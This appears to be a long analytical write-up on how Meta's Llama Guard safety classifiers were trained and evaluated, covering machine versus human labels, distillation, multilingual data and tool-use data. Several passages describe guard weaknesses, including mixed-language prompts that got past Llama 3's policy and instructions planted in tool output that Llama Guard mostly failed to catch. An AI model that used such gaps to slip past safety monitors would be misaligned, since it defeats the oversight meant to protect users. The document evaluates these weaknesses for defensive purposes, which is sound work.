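| English core | Mostly Anthropic's crowdworkers | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | People at first; unstated for the new taxonomy |
| Data from Llama 3's safety training | Mostly people, some models | People and models | Unstated |
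| Extra unsafe responses | Unstated | A model told not to refuse | Llama 3 |
| Corrections during cleaning | – | – | People and Llama 3 |

The extra unsafe responses may have taught Llama Guard 3 to judge a response by its prompt. They answer adversarial prompts, so in most of the new pairs both the prompt and the response are unsafe, and a guard can label the response correctly from the prompt alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found signs of this shortcut. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a blank space, and had each guard classify the response. Although a blank can't break any policy, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of only 16 per cent after unsafe prompts, compared with 63 per cent after safe ones.

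The first Llama Guard was trained on labels from Meta's staff and had the same weakness in a milder form (29 per cent after unsafe prompts), so machine labels can't be the whole explanation, though they could have made it worse. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that annotators asked to judge only the response may judge the whole exchange instead. If Llama 3 did this, it would have marked some harmless responses to unsafe prompts as unsafe.

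### Prompts from Llama 3's own safety training

Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Most of the data for this came from people working for outside vendors. Meta found that their work could contain errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policy was subtle, and built AI-assisted annotation tools to help check it.

The vendors' data included adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts, which resemble the adversarial ones but should get a helpful answer. Meta gives an example of a borderline prompt from its test data, a question about how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Such prompts would also help train a guard model.

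Models wrote more adversarial prompts, using several methods that Meta mentions. In one, a model is given examples and instructions and writes similar prompts. In another, it changes an existing prompt to fit a newly discovered type of attack. A third, Rainbow Teaming, searches for prompts that differ in several ways at once, such as the hazard and the style of attack, so that the collection isn't mostly variations on one attack.

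Any of these prompts could have entered the guard's training set, because Meta reports reusing "the data collected for safety finetuning". Meta doesn't say how much of that data it reused or whether it included all the types of prompts. It mentions the reuse only when discussing new capabilities such as languages and tools, so the English part of the set may contain few or no model-written prompts. Any that were included could have filled some gaps in Anthropic's data, which had no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character.

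The same source could have supplied responses. Meta's annotation teams wrote answers to safety prompts under detailed guidelines, and Meta used both models and human editors to improve the tone of older refusals. Meta also trained Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. These pairs would suit a guard model well because the two responses can have different correct labels. Many refusals in one approved tone would be less useful, because the guard might learn to treat the tone as a sign of safety.

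### "Slightly better" human labels

Meta found that labelling prompts was "a much harder task for both humans and LLMs" than labelling responses. It gives no reason, but a labeller can see from a response what the chatbot did, and often has to guess what the user wanted when labelling a prompt. For example, someone who asks how bakeries stop customers from stealing cakes could be a new shop owner or a thief, though the chatbot's answer may be safe in either case.

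Meta found human labels for prompts "slightly better" than Llama 3's, especially for borderline cases. It says its full process, which repeated the labelling and cleaning, reduced the noise further. It does not report how often people agreed with one another or with Llama 3, or what it compared the two sets of labels against. That would have to be a third set that Meta trusted more than either.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing figures for a different data set in *Paved with True Intents*. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection for training guard models, and kept those that a classifier rated as having a 0.35 to 0.65 probability of harm. For each of 1,275 prompts, people then described what the user wanted and assigned a label.

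Their labels matched the original ones for 72 per cent of the prompts. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) classifies the WildGuardMix training set as not human-labelled, so this is roughly a comparison between people and a machine. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. If half the prompts were harmful, that corresponds to agreement on about 78 per cent of all prompts (0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.775), only a little higher than people's agreement with the original labels.

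Ferrao and colleagues also compared descriptions of what users wanted, using a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. Different people's descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62, while Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions scored 0.50 against the human ones. The comparison covers descriptions rather than labels, but it fits Meta's finding that people have a modest advantage on borderline prompts. The advantage is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

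For responses, the best comparison is the data set that Ghosh and colleagues built at NVIDIA. At least three people labelled each conversation, and they agreed about 74 per cent of the time. They gave one verdict for the whole exchange, so a polite refusal to a harmful prompt could be labelled "unsafe". To fix this, NVIDIA had three models vote on the response whenever people had marked the conversation unsafe. Guards trained with the models' votes classified responses substantially better than guards trained with the whole-conversation verdicts.

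This division of work resembles Meta's, in that people were most useful on prompts and models labelled the responses. But it doesn't show that models judge responses better than people do, because NVIDIA never asked people to judge the responses alone.

In Meta's own English tests, Llama Guard 3-8B has an F1 of 0.947 on prompts and 0.939 on responses. This is a little puzzling, because if prompts were much harder to label, the guard should match the prompt labels less often. The test prompts may have been mostly clear-cut, or the test labels may have come from the same process as the training labels, in which case the guard could match them even where they were wrong.

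### When a Llama judges a Llama

A language model wrote the generated responses, Llama 3 labelled them, and Meta used the labelled responses to train Llama Guard 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. If the first model was also a Llama, as seems likely, all three could share the same errors.

Suppose a user asks about heating a room during a power cut, and the chatbot replies that a charcoal grill is fine indoors if a window is open. The grill gives off carbon monoxide, so the reply is dangerous and violates the policy's rule against presenting dangerous activities as safe. But a model that has learned this false claim will both write the reply and label it "safe". The guard then learns the error from the label, though it may already have learned it in its original training.

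Errors of this kind do more damage than random ones. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that randomly changing training labels lowered a small guard classifier's F1 score by only 0.81 points (on a scale of 100) for every 10 per cent of labels changed. Random errors occur in both directions and largely cancel out. If a labeller makes the same mistake about every charcoal grill, the classifier learns that mistake as a rule, and more data from the same labeller reinforces it.

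Models of the same family tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, against about 13 per cent by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. In a smaller comparison, two large Llama models with closely related text components gave the same answer in 97 per cent of their joint errors. These results come from quiz questions rather than safety verdicts, but many verdicts depend on the sort of facts that appear in quizzes.

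A labeller could also simply be lenient towards its own family's writing. The evidence for this is mixed:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency among Claude, Gemini and GPT judges.
- *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental health conversations, found no such pattern when it compared a GPT judge with a Gemini one.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found no bias towards the family among Llama judges, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

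None of these tests used Meta's labelling task. On this evidence, shared blind spots are a more serious concern for Llama Guard than favouritism.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on responses from ten chatbots under attack. Llama Guard 3 had its lowest F1, 0.60, on responses from Llama 2, and scored between 0.74 and 0.91 on the other nine chatbots. This may not reflect such a blind spot, because eight of the nine guards did worst on Llama 2, including one built on Mistral, a rival company's model. Llama 2 probably resisted most of the attacks, and F1 falls when unsafe responses are rare. Liu and colleagues suspect a different problem, that a guard trained on one family's responses becomes less reliable on those of other chatbots.

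Meta addresses the worry about shared errors by having people clean the data. People don't share a Llama model's training, so they can catch mistakes that Llama 3 would repeat on a second reading. How many they caught depends on which examples they saw, and Meta does not say how it chose them. If it sent them only the cases where two Llama labels disagreed, they would not have seen the charcoal response, because Llama 3 would have labeled it safe both times. A random sample would have included some such errors.

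More machine checks would be a weak substitute. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and estimated that together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives nearly the same figure:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

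If the same model reads a response twice in the same way, *r* is close to 1 and the second reading adds almost nothing. Using different models helps more because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, they often disagree about whether a response is safe. But a judge from another company may still make the same errors, since Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that the most accurate models share many errors across companies.

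To test whether Llama 3 is more likely to miss unsafe responses from Llama models, Meta could have several people label a random sample of the responses Llama 3 labelled, without seeing its labels. It would also need responses from other chatbots and a judge model from outside the Llama family. If Llama 3 missed 10 per cent of the unsafe Llama responses but only 4 per cent of those from other chatbots, while the outside judge missed 6 per cent of each, the likely cause would be that Llama 3 was judging responses from its own model family. Training two guards on the same responses, one with human labels and one with Llama 3's, would then show how much the labelling errors affect a guard's performance.

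*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) provides the closest outside check. Individual raters agreed with Llama Guard 3-8B's verdicts on responses 74 to 81 per cent of the time, which is close to the agreement among NVIDIA's annotators. This is reassuring about the guard's general quality, but it doesn't show whether Llama 3 would have made the same errors.

Machine labels may also raise a guard model's confidence in its wrong verdicts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels gave their wrong verdicts an average probability of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for those trained on labels from two language models. If the same holds for Llama Guard, an operator who sends only uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would miss more of the errors.

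### Learning from another guard's probabilities

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, the compressed version for phones, was trained on another kind of machine label. Meta removed parts of a 1B model, stored its weights as 4-bit numbers, and used distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible token. Meta names the teacher inconsistently, but it was evidently Llama Guard 3-8B.

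In ordinary fine-tuning, the student sees only the correct verdict. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L(label) = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is the correct token at position *t* and qₜ(yₜ) is the probability that the student gives it. The standard distillation loss replaces the single correct token with the teacher's probabilities pₜ(v) for every token *v*:

L(distillation) = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

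This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the label for the question about how bakeries prevent theft is "safe", but the teacher gives "safe" a probability of 0.7 and "unsafe" 0.3. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "safe" towards 1, while distillation pushes it towards 0.7. The student therefore learns that the prompt is borderline, which it couldn't learn from the label alone.

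The student model learns the teacher's mistakes in the same way. If people labelled a prompt "unsafe" but the teacher gives that label a probability of only 0.2, distillation pulls the student towards 0.2. Meta applied distillation during supervised training, so the original labels probably influenced the student too. If both losses had equal weight, the student's target would be 0.6, halfway between the label's 1 and the teacher's 0.2, and it would still flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

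Meta reports a substantial improvement from distillation. The compressed model reached an F1 of 0.904 on English responses, slightly above the uncompressed 1B model's 0.899 but below the 8B model's 0.939. In distillation, the student model learns from a teacher model's predictions on every training example, including those that people had labelled.

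## Training data in languages other than English

All the fine-tuning data for the first Llama Guard was in English, and the Hugging Face model card for Llama Guard 2 describes no data in other languages. With Llama Guard 3, Meta added support for French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It trained the model on what it calls multilingual data, a term that could cover data from several different origins.

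### Written, translated or generated

A German prompt in a training set may come from a German speaker who made it up, a person who translated an English prompt, translation software, or a language model told to write a harmful request in German. The same goes for responses.

Suppose the English data contains the bakery prompt. A good translator would write a German sentence about walking out with a cake without paying. But a German who wanted the cake might type "Wie lass ich beim Bäcker ne Torte mitgehen?" The idiom *mitgehen lassen* means "to steal" but is literally "to let come along", so the sentence contains no word for theft or payment. Training data made only of translations might not include a labelled example of this idiom, even if the translations were good.

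Native speakers also bring up local subjects. *SEA-Guard*, a 2026 paper on a guard model for Southeast Asia, reports that machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages and that translated data often leaves out local food, traditions and history. It therefore builds its training data around local culture. Real users also mix languages, while translated data sets normally keep to one language per message. Meta's red team found that mixing several languages in one prompt could easily lead Llama 3 to break its policy.

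A great practical advantage of translation is that translated examples can keep the labels of their English originals. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) copied labels this way into 16 languages in *PolyGuard* and had three people check each of 50 examples per language. The majority label for the English text almost always matched the majority label for its translation, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.94. Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (0.46). Translation seems to preserve labels quite well, and its main drawback is probably that it misses material nobody wrote in English.

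### Seven more languages in Llama Guard 3

Meta's phrase "human and synthetically generated data," which covers the multilingual conversations, is ambiguous and could fit all four origins. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak, et al., 2024) describes the compressed model's multilingual data in the same words. The harmless prompts that Meta added to the 8B model's training data to reduce false alarms were also in several languages. One such prompt might be a Spanish question about how to kill time (*matar el tiempo*).

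While training Llama 3, Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, partly because safety policies are subtle and context differs between languages. This gave Meta a reason to collect data for each language. Some languages benefited from data in others, while some needed more of their own. Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts in rounds and tracked both the chatbot's violations and its needless refusals.

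That finding concerns a chatbot. English training may carry over better to a guard, which only has to recognise unsafe answers rather than produce safe ones. Even for chatbots, the gap may be modest by now. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human judgements of responses, reports that safeguards in other languages tend to lag only slightly behind those in English.

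Meta compared Llama Guard 3-8B with its predecessor on an internal test that combines prompts and responses:

| Language | F1, Llama Guard 2 | F1, Llama Guard 3 | False positive rate, Llama Guard 2 | False positive rate, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| German | 0.795 | 0.877 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.873 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
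| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Thai | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.078 | 0.030 |

Average F1 rose from 0.823 to 0.876, but Italian alone accounts for about half of the gain. The false positive rate in Italian hardly changed, so Llama Guard 3 must have caught many more of the unsafe Italian examples. In Spanish, F1 stayed level while the false positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.023. If half the Spanish examples were unsafe, recall rose from about 0.78 to 0.80, but the extra false positives offset the effect on F1.

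Meta writes that Llama Guard 3 has "much lower false positive rates". This is true in English, where the rate for responses fell from 0.081 to 0.040. Across the other seven languages, the average fell only from 0.041 to 0.038, and the rate rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish. The rates might have been higher without the harmless prompts, but Meta published no comparison with a model trained without them.

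The combined scores also don't show that Llama Guard 3 was weaker on responses, especially in languages other than English. For prompts, recall was 0.899 in the other languages and 0.943 in English. For responses, it was 0.805 in the other languages and 0.931 in English, so Llama Guard 3 missed about 20 per cent of unsafe responses in other languages and 7 per cent in English. Its effect on Llama 3 also varied by language. When Meta used it to filter both prompts and responses, violations fell by 86 per cent in English, 77 per cent in German, 51 per cent in Thai and 48 per cent in Italian.

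### How much came from the base model

Llama Guard 2 did surprisingly well for a model with no documented training in these languages. In six of them, all but Italian, its F1 was at least 0.795 and it beat GPT-4, though GPT-4 had not been trained on Meta's policy. Its base model, Llama 3 8B, had learned something of other languages in pretraining, and Llama Guard 2 could evidently apply what it learned from English safety data to them. Some of the undescribed "additional Llama 3 safety data" may also have been in other languages.

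Llama Guard 3 has a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new data. Meta reports no test of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the English data alone, which would have shown how much the multilingual data added.

Some results suggest that much of what Llama Guard 3-8B learned in its supported languages carried over to others. Fedorov and colleagues tested the 8B model and two smaller ones in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which are not on the 8B model's list of supported languages. They did not test Thai, which is on the list. The 8B model had an F1 of 0.890 in Vietnamese and 0.915 in Indonesian. Its Indonesian score was higher than its score in any supported language tested except English and French. Either Meta had Indonesian training data that it didn't list, or the model performed well without any.

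*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It also tested the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same text, using a prompt that listed Meta's category names. On Thai responses, the chat model had an AUPRC of 0.695 and Llama Guard 3-8B had 0.887. On Tamil responses, the scores were 0.660 and 0.873. The guard's advantage was slightly larger in Tamil, even though it supports Thai and not Tamil.

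This suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning the task in any language rather than from examples in the language being tested. The comparison is imperfect because Meta built the guard from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 rather than the chat version, and could have had some Tamil data.

### Llama Guard 4's additions

For Llama Guard 4, Meta reused the data from Llama Guard 3-8B and the Vision model and added more, including multilingual data "both written by expert human annotators and translated from English". This wording is from NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces much of Meta's card. It is clearer than anything Meta wrote about Llama Guard 3, but it is still unclear whether people or software did the translating. NVIDIA calls the data "human-annotated", which would be accurate even for machine translations if people labelled them.

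The use of translated data is slightly surprising, because Meta tried to avoid machine translation when it fine-tuned Llama 3. It cited unnatural wording and biases involving names, gender and culture, and it didn't want the model to see only tasks rooted in English-speaking culture. It made one exception, for mathematical reasoning problems, whose language is simple. The language of safety prompts is much less simple, since they often contain slang and hints.

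Other developers do use machine translation. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba translated safety data into 15 additional languages with its own model, then checked the results with automatic tests and manual review of random samples. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also lists each language's share of about 1.19 million examples, including Chinese (26.6 per cent), English (21.9 per cent) and Thai (2.5 per cent). Meta has not published this breakdown for any version of Llama Guard.

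On Meta's own test of responses, Llama Guard 4 averaged 43 per cent recall, a 3 per cent false positive rate and 51 per cent F1 across the seven languages. Compared with Llama Guard 3-8B, F1 was the same, recall was 2 points lower and the false positive rate fell by 1 point. In English, F1 rose by 8 points to 61 per cent. The added multilingual data therefore brought no visible gain in the languages it was meant for.

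The figures imply a recall of about 45 per cent for Llama Guard 3-8B, which had scored 80.5 per cent on multilingual responses in Meta's 2024 test. A smaller share of unsafe examples in the newer test wouldn't lower recall, so that test must contain harder responses or apply the policy differently. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

The new data may have helped even though F1 did not change. Meta did no further pretraining after removing Llama 4 Scout's routed experts. If those experts held some of the model's knowledge of other languages, the new data may have only made up for that loss.

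### Tests by other researchers

Kumar and colleagues built a test of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages, including English, by translating an English data set with GPT-4o. F1 rose from 0.609 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.680 for Llama Guard 3 on prompts, and from 0.636 to 0.657 on responses. Both gains are smaller than Italian's in Meta's test, and Meta doesn't support most of the 17 languages.

They also ran the models on older test sets. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, F1 rose from 0.624 to 0.781 outside English and from 0.775 to 0.799 in English. A larger gain outside English is what one would expect if the multilingual data had worked. But MultiJail has flaws, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses some of its prompts as examples of mistranslation. On XSafety, which also covers ten languages, scores rose more in English (0.537 to 0.608)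 than in the other languages (0.223 to 0.257).

Outside tests of Llama Guard 4 gave worse results than Meta's. The Qwen team ran it on Kumar and colleagues' responses, and its average F1 was 0.534, down from 0.658 for Llama Guard 3-8B. Qwen makes a competing guard, but it has no obvious reason to favour one Llama Guard over another. Tasawong and colleagues also found a decline, using 600 English prompt-response pairs that Google's software translated and fluent speakers then edited. The table shows the response scores from both tests.

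| Test and measure | Language | Supported by Meta | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' test, F1 | English | Yes | 0.697 | 0.664 |
| | French | Yes | 0.671 | 0.554 |
| | Italian | Yes | 0.664 | 0.533 |
| | Spanish | Yes | 0.672 | 0.553 |
| | Arabic | No | 0.626 | 0.468 |
| | Japanese | No | 0.658 | 0.496 |
| Tasawong and colleagues' test, AUPRC | English | Yes | 0.921 | 0.881 |
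| | Thai | Yes | 0.887 | 0.830 |
| | Indonesian | No | 0.899 | 0.843 |
| | Tamil | No | 0.873 | 0.653 |
| | Burmese | No | 0.772 | 0.655 |

Bad translation is unlikely to explain the decline, since the decline also appears in the human-edited test. The threshold explains some of it. On Thai responses, F1 fell by 0.099 but AUPRC by only 0.057, and the false positive rate also fell, so Llama Guard 4 flags less at the usual threshold. An operator could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold. But a lower threshold would increase false positives on Tamil prompts, where Llama Guard 4 already wrongly flagged 45 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 11 per cent for Llama Guard 3-8B.

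Tasawong and colleagues also had native speakers write safe and unsafe prompts about local places, festivals and public figures, in both their own language and English. Llama Guard 3-8B had an AUPRC of 0.973 on the English versions and 0.957 on the local-language ones. So idioms like the one in the bakery example may matter less than one would fear, at least when the writer's intention is plain. Llama Guard 4 had a larger drop, from 0.946 in English to 0.847 in the local languages.

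Both models did far worse on requests for content that promotes local taboos. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 0.474 in the local languages and only 0.567 on the same requests in English, so language was not the main difficulty. Tasawong and colleagues' scoring lowers these figures somewhat, because they counted merely sensitive prompts as safe, which reduced the share of unsafe examples.

Their annotators also required text to be culturally appropriate for people in the country concerned, a rule that Meta's policy lacks. They labeled a question about how to violate alms-giving traditions in Myanmar as unsafe, while Llama Guard 3-8B had classified it as safe. None of Meta's categories clearly covers that question, so the model may have applied Meta's policy correctly. To catch such requests, an operator would have to add a rule about local customs, and a guard model would need training examples from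 people who know those customs.

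## Training data for search tools and code interpreters

Meta released Llama Guard 3-8B with Llama 3.1, a family of chatbots that can search the web and run Python programs. Few existing training examples involved either tool, so Meta built two new sets, one for search and one for code interpreters.

### What the guard has to judge

Without tools, a chatbot can draw only on its training and what the user typed. If a user asks for a local bakery owner's home address, it probably doesn't know. With a search tool, the same prompt is much more likely to produce a harmful response, because the chatbot may find the address in a leaked customer list and repeat it, which violates the policy's privacy category (S7). Llama Guard has no separate category for search, so it applies its ordinary hazard categories to responses that contain material from the web.

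With a code interpreter, the response may be a program, and the guard has to judge what it would do when it runs, because a harmful program may contain no alarming words. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt et al., 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, warns that users could try to break into the computer that runs the interpreter or use it to attack other systems. The main protection is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Bhatt and colleagues treat a chatbot's refusal as an extra layer of defence, and a guard model can add another.

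Meta's category Code Interpreter Abuse (S14) includes programs that overload the machine, escape from the sandbox or gain permissions they shouldn't have. Some of these programs also violate Non-Violent Crimes (S2), which includes hacking.

Anthropic's red-teaming prompts were not useful for training Llama Guard on search tools and code interpreters, because the crowdworkers who wrote them presumably talked to an assistant that had neither. They finished in June 2022, and in April 2024 Bhatt and colleagues still described linking language models to code interpreters as a "recent trend".

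### Search: text from a model, facts from the web

For search, Meta started with a "collected and synthetic" set of prompts. It doesn't say what share of the prompts were collected, or whether those came from hired writers or real users.

Meta then retrieved results through the Brave Search API, which lets programs query the Brave search engine. Llama 3 also uses Brave when it searches for users, so the results should resemble those it would get in a real product. Finally, Llama 3 generated a response to each prompt based on the results.

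Llama 3 wrote the responses in the search-tool training data, but much of the information in them came from web pages. The examples therefore include names, addresses and recent events that a model could not reliably produce from memory. Meta does not say whether the training conversations included the search results or only the final response. A guard given only the response can detect a home address, but it can't determine whether the chatbot copied it from a page or made it up.

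Meta may have told Llama 3 not to refuse in order to get enough unsafe responses, as it did with a model used elsewhere in the training set. Meta does not say who or what labelled the search examples.

### Code: models on both sides of the conversation

For code interpreter abuse, a language model wrote both safe and unsafe prompts. A second model, which had no safety training, then wrote programs that fulfilled them.

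People still helped produce the training data. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's next round of security tests, reports that the researchers behind it added the category to Llama Guard's taxonomy and provided the data. They may have written the instructions for the models, but according to Meta, models wrote all the prompts and responses.

| Part | Search examples | Code interpreter examples |
|---|---|---|
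| Prompt | Partly collected, partly written by a model | Written by a model |
| Material from the tool | Results from Brave Search | None mentioned |
| Response | Written by Llama 3 | Written by a model without safety training |
| Label | Source unstated | Source unstated |

Meta may not have needed anyone to label the code examples. When it instructed a model to write an unsafe prompt, it knew the intended class and could have used that class as the label. Meta used both Llama 3 and human annotators to clean its data, so either may have corrected some labels later.

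Labeling each example with its intended class would mislabel it whenever the model failed at its task. A model asked to write a harmful program might produce one that does nothing, and the guard would learn to flag harmless code. A model asked to write a safe but borderline prompt might write an abusive one, and the guard would learn to allow abuse. Running the programs in a sandbox would expose many of those that don't work. In their own tests, Bhatt and colleagues had a model read the code instead, because running it would have been riskier and more expensive.

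Even with perfect labels, these examples encourage Llama Guard to judge a response by its prompt. The programs do what the prompts ask, so a prompt and its program are normally either both safe or both unsafe. As Meta describes it, the code data has no examples in which a chatbot refuses a malicious request or responds with something harmless.

### A harmless request near the boundary

For the safe examples, Meta focused on requests that were almost unsafe. Suppose the bakery's owner uploads a sales file so large that the program crashes. She asks the chatbot to check how much memory the machine has free before it tries again, and the chatbot writes a program that prints the number. Both the prompt and the response are safe, but an intruder might also begin by asking about the machine. Some of the malicious prompts in *CyberSecEval 2* try to gather information about the system.

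If all the safe training examples were requests such as "add up the March sales", the guard could learn that any question about the machine is unsafe. This rule might make no mistakes on the training data, but it would flag the bakery owner's request. When Meta includes her request and labels it "safe", the rule produces an error, and training pushes the guard towards a finer distinction, perhaps between programs that read information any user may see and programs that try to get around a restriction.

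Meta mentions this focus on borderline cases only for the safe examples. If most of the unsafe examples were blatant, the training data contained many harmless requests that look suspicious and far fewer cases of subtle abuse. Training on that mix could have reduced false alarms partly by lowering recall.

### Large gains on Meta's own test

Meta compared Llama Guard 3-8B with Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 on an internal test that combines prompts and responses:

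| Model | Search: F1 | Search: AUPRC | Search: false positive rate | Code: F1 | Code: AUPRC | Code: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.749 | 0.794 | 0.284 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.856 | 0.938 | 0.174 | 0.885 | 0.967 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.732 | – | 0.525 | 0.636 | – | 0.90 |

Meta does not report recall for the two tools separately, but the table allows a rough estimate. If half the examples were unsafe, recall rose from about 0.77 to 0.88 on search, but only from about 0.87 to 0.89 on code. Nearly all the improvement on code therefore came from a drop in false alarms, which the borderline examples were meant to produce. Half is a reasonable guess because Meta's other figures for tool use imply that about 50 per cent of the prompts and 41 per cent of the responses were unsafe.

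Llama Guard 2 was a weak baseline on code. Its F1 was 0.683, only slightly above the 0.67 that a guard would get by flagging everything on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Its policy had no category for code interpreter abuse, and neither does the MLCommons taxonomy, which Meta says it used to prompt GPT-4. The comparison shows that Llama Guard 3 learned something Llama Guard 2 lacked, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new examples from that of the newer base model.

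Across both tools, Llama Guard 3-8B still performed worse on responses, with an F1 of 0.825, than on prompts, with an F1 of 0.920. It wrongly flagged 17.6 per cent of safe tool-use responses, compared with 4 per cent of safe English responses in Meta's general test.

Meta does not reveal where the test examples came from. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 90 per cent of the safe code examples, which would be unlikely if they were ordinary requests, such as adding up sales figures. The safe test examples were therefore probably borderline, like those in the training data, and Meta may have set aside some of the generated examples for testing.

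If so, the scores probably overstate how well the guard detects real abuse. Prompts from one model tend to share phrasing, which Llama Guard 3 could have learned in training and relied on in the test. Any labeling errors shared by the training and test sets would also raise its score. Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 had neither advantage, so the test would exaggerate the gap between them and Llama Guard 3. The measured false positive rate could be higher than in real use, because most real requests to a code interpreter are ordinary calculations, which should be easier to classify than borderline cases.

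A fairer test would use prompts from both security specialists and ordinary users, labeled by people who had not seen the generated data. Meta's published security test does not meet this standard. It uses the 500 prompts from *CyberSecEval 2*, all of which are malicious. Llama 3's compliance rate fell to zero with Llama Guard 3 in place, but a guard that blocked everything would have achieved the same result.

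The guard also had little abuse to prevent. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports that, without a guard, the largest Llama 3 model complied with only 1 per cent of the prompts, or about 5 out of 500. Meta has also given the rate as 10.4 per cent, which would be 52 prompts and would make the reduction larger. The researchers who ran the test had also supplied the guard's training data, and they expected real attackers to find ways around the guard.

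They also tested requests for help with cyberattacks, which Llama Guard covers under Non-Violent Crimes. With Llama Guard 3 filtering prompts and responses, violations fell by only about half (50.4 per cent for the 405B model and 53.9 per cent for the 70B). False refusals of borderline requests rose from almost none to 10 per cent. Llama Guard 3 may have done better on interpreter abuse because it had training data made for that purpose, but the two sets of prompts could also differ in difficulty.

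### Later models and outside tests

The 1B and Vision guards lack the Code Interpreter Abuse category. Meta's prompt guide for the two models describes it after the default list, so an operator can add it, but the guide does not include it among the categories used in training.

Llama Guard 4 includes the category again, but doesn't apply it to images, such as a screenshot of a program. NVIDIA mentions no new code examples in Llama Guard 4's training data, which suggests that Meta reused those from Llama Guard 3-8B. The published scores for Llama Guard 4 are averages over the other 13 categories, so they can't be compared with the earlier score of 0.885.

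No independent test seems to report a reliable score for this category alone. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a different project from the multilingual *PolyGuard*, includes misuse of code interpreters in a cybersecurity test that also covers malware and phishing. The false positive rates below are estimates that assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

| Guard model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate (estimate) |
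|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.880 | 0.862 | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.835 | 0.759 | 0.06 |

Llama Guard 3-8B raised fewer false alarms than its predecessor but missed more than twice as many unsafe examples. Training on borderline safe examples could have this effect, though Meta changed much else between the two versions. The test is independent of Meta, but its examples also came from models. Kang and colleagues generated the unsafe examples using models with little or no safety training, then generated safe counterparts on the same topics.

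*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama Guard 3-8B could identify unsafe tool calls by AI agents before the agents made them. When the harmful request came from the user, the guard caught 81 per cent of the unsafe calls, with an F1 of 0.864. In two other test sets, the user's task was harmless but an attacker had planted different instructions, for example in text that a tool returned. The guard caught only 15 and 22 per cent of the unsafe calls in these sets, with F1 scores of 0.248 and 0.333.

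The low scores are not surprising, because Meta describes no training examples with planted instructions. The policy also has no category for actions the user did not request, and Meta offers Prompt Guard for such attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had even lower F1 scores on these two sets, at 0.136 and 0.032.

A guard that Mou and colleagues trained on labelled tool calls scored 0.948 on the first set and 0.862 on the second. Some of its training data came from other parts of the first set, which makes the 0.948 less impressive, but none came from the second. Mou and colleagues also used a different training method, and their guard wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

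## Image data and the mixture behind Llama Guard 4

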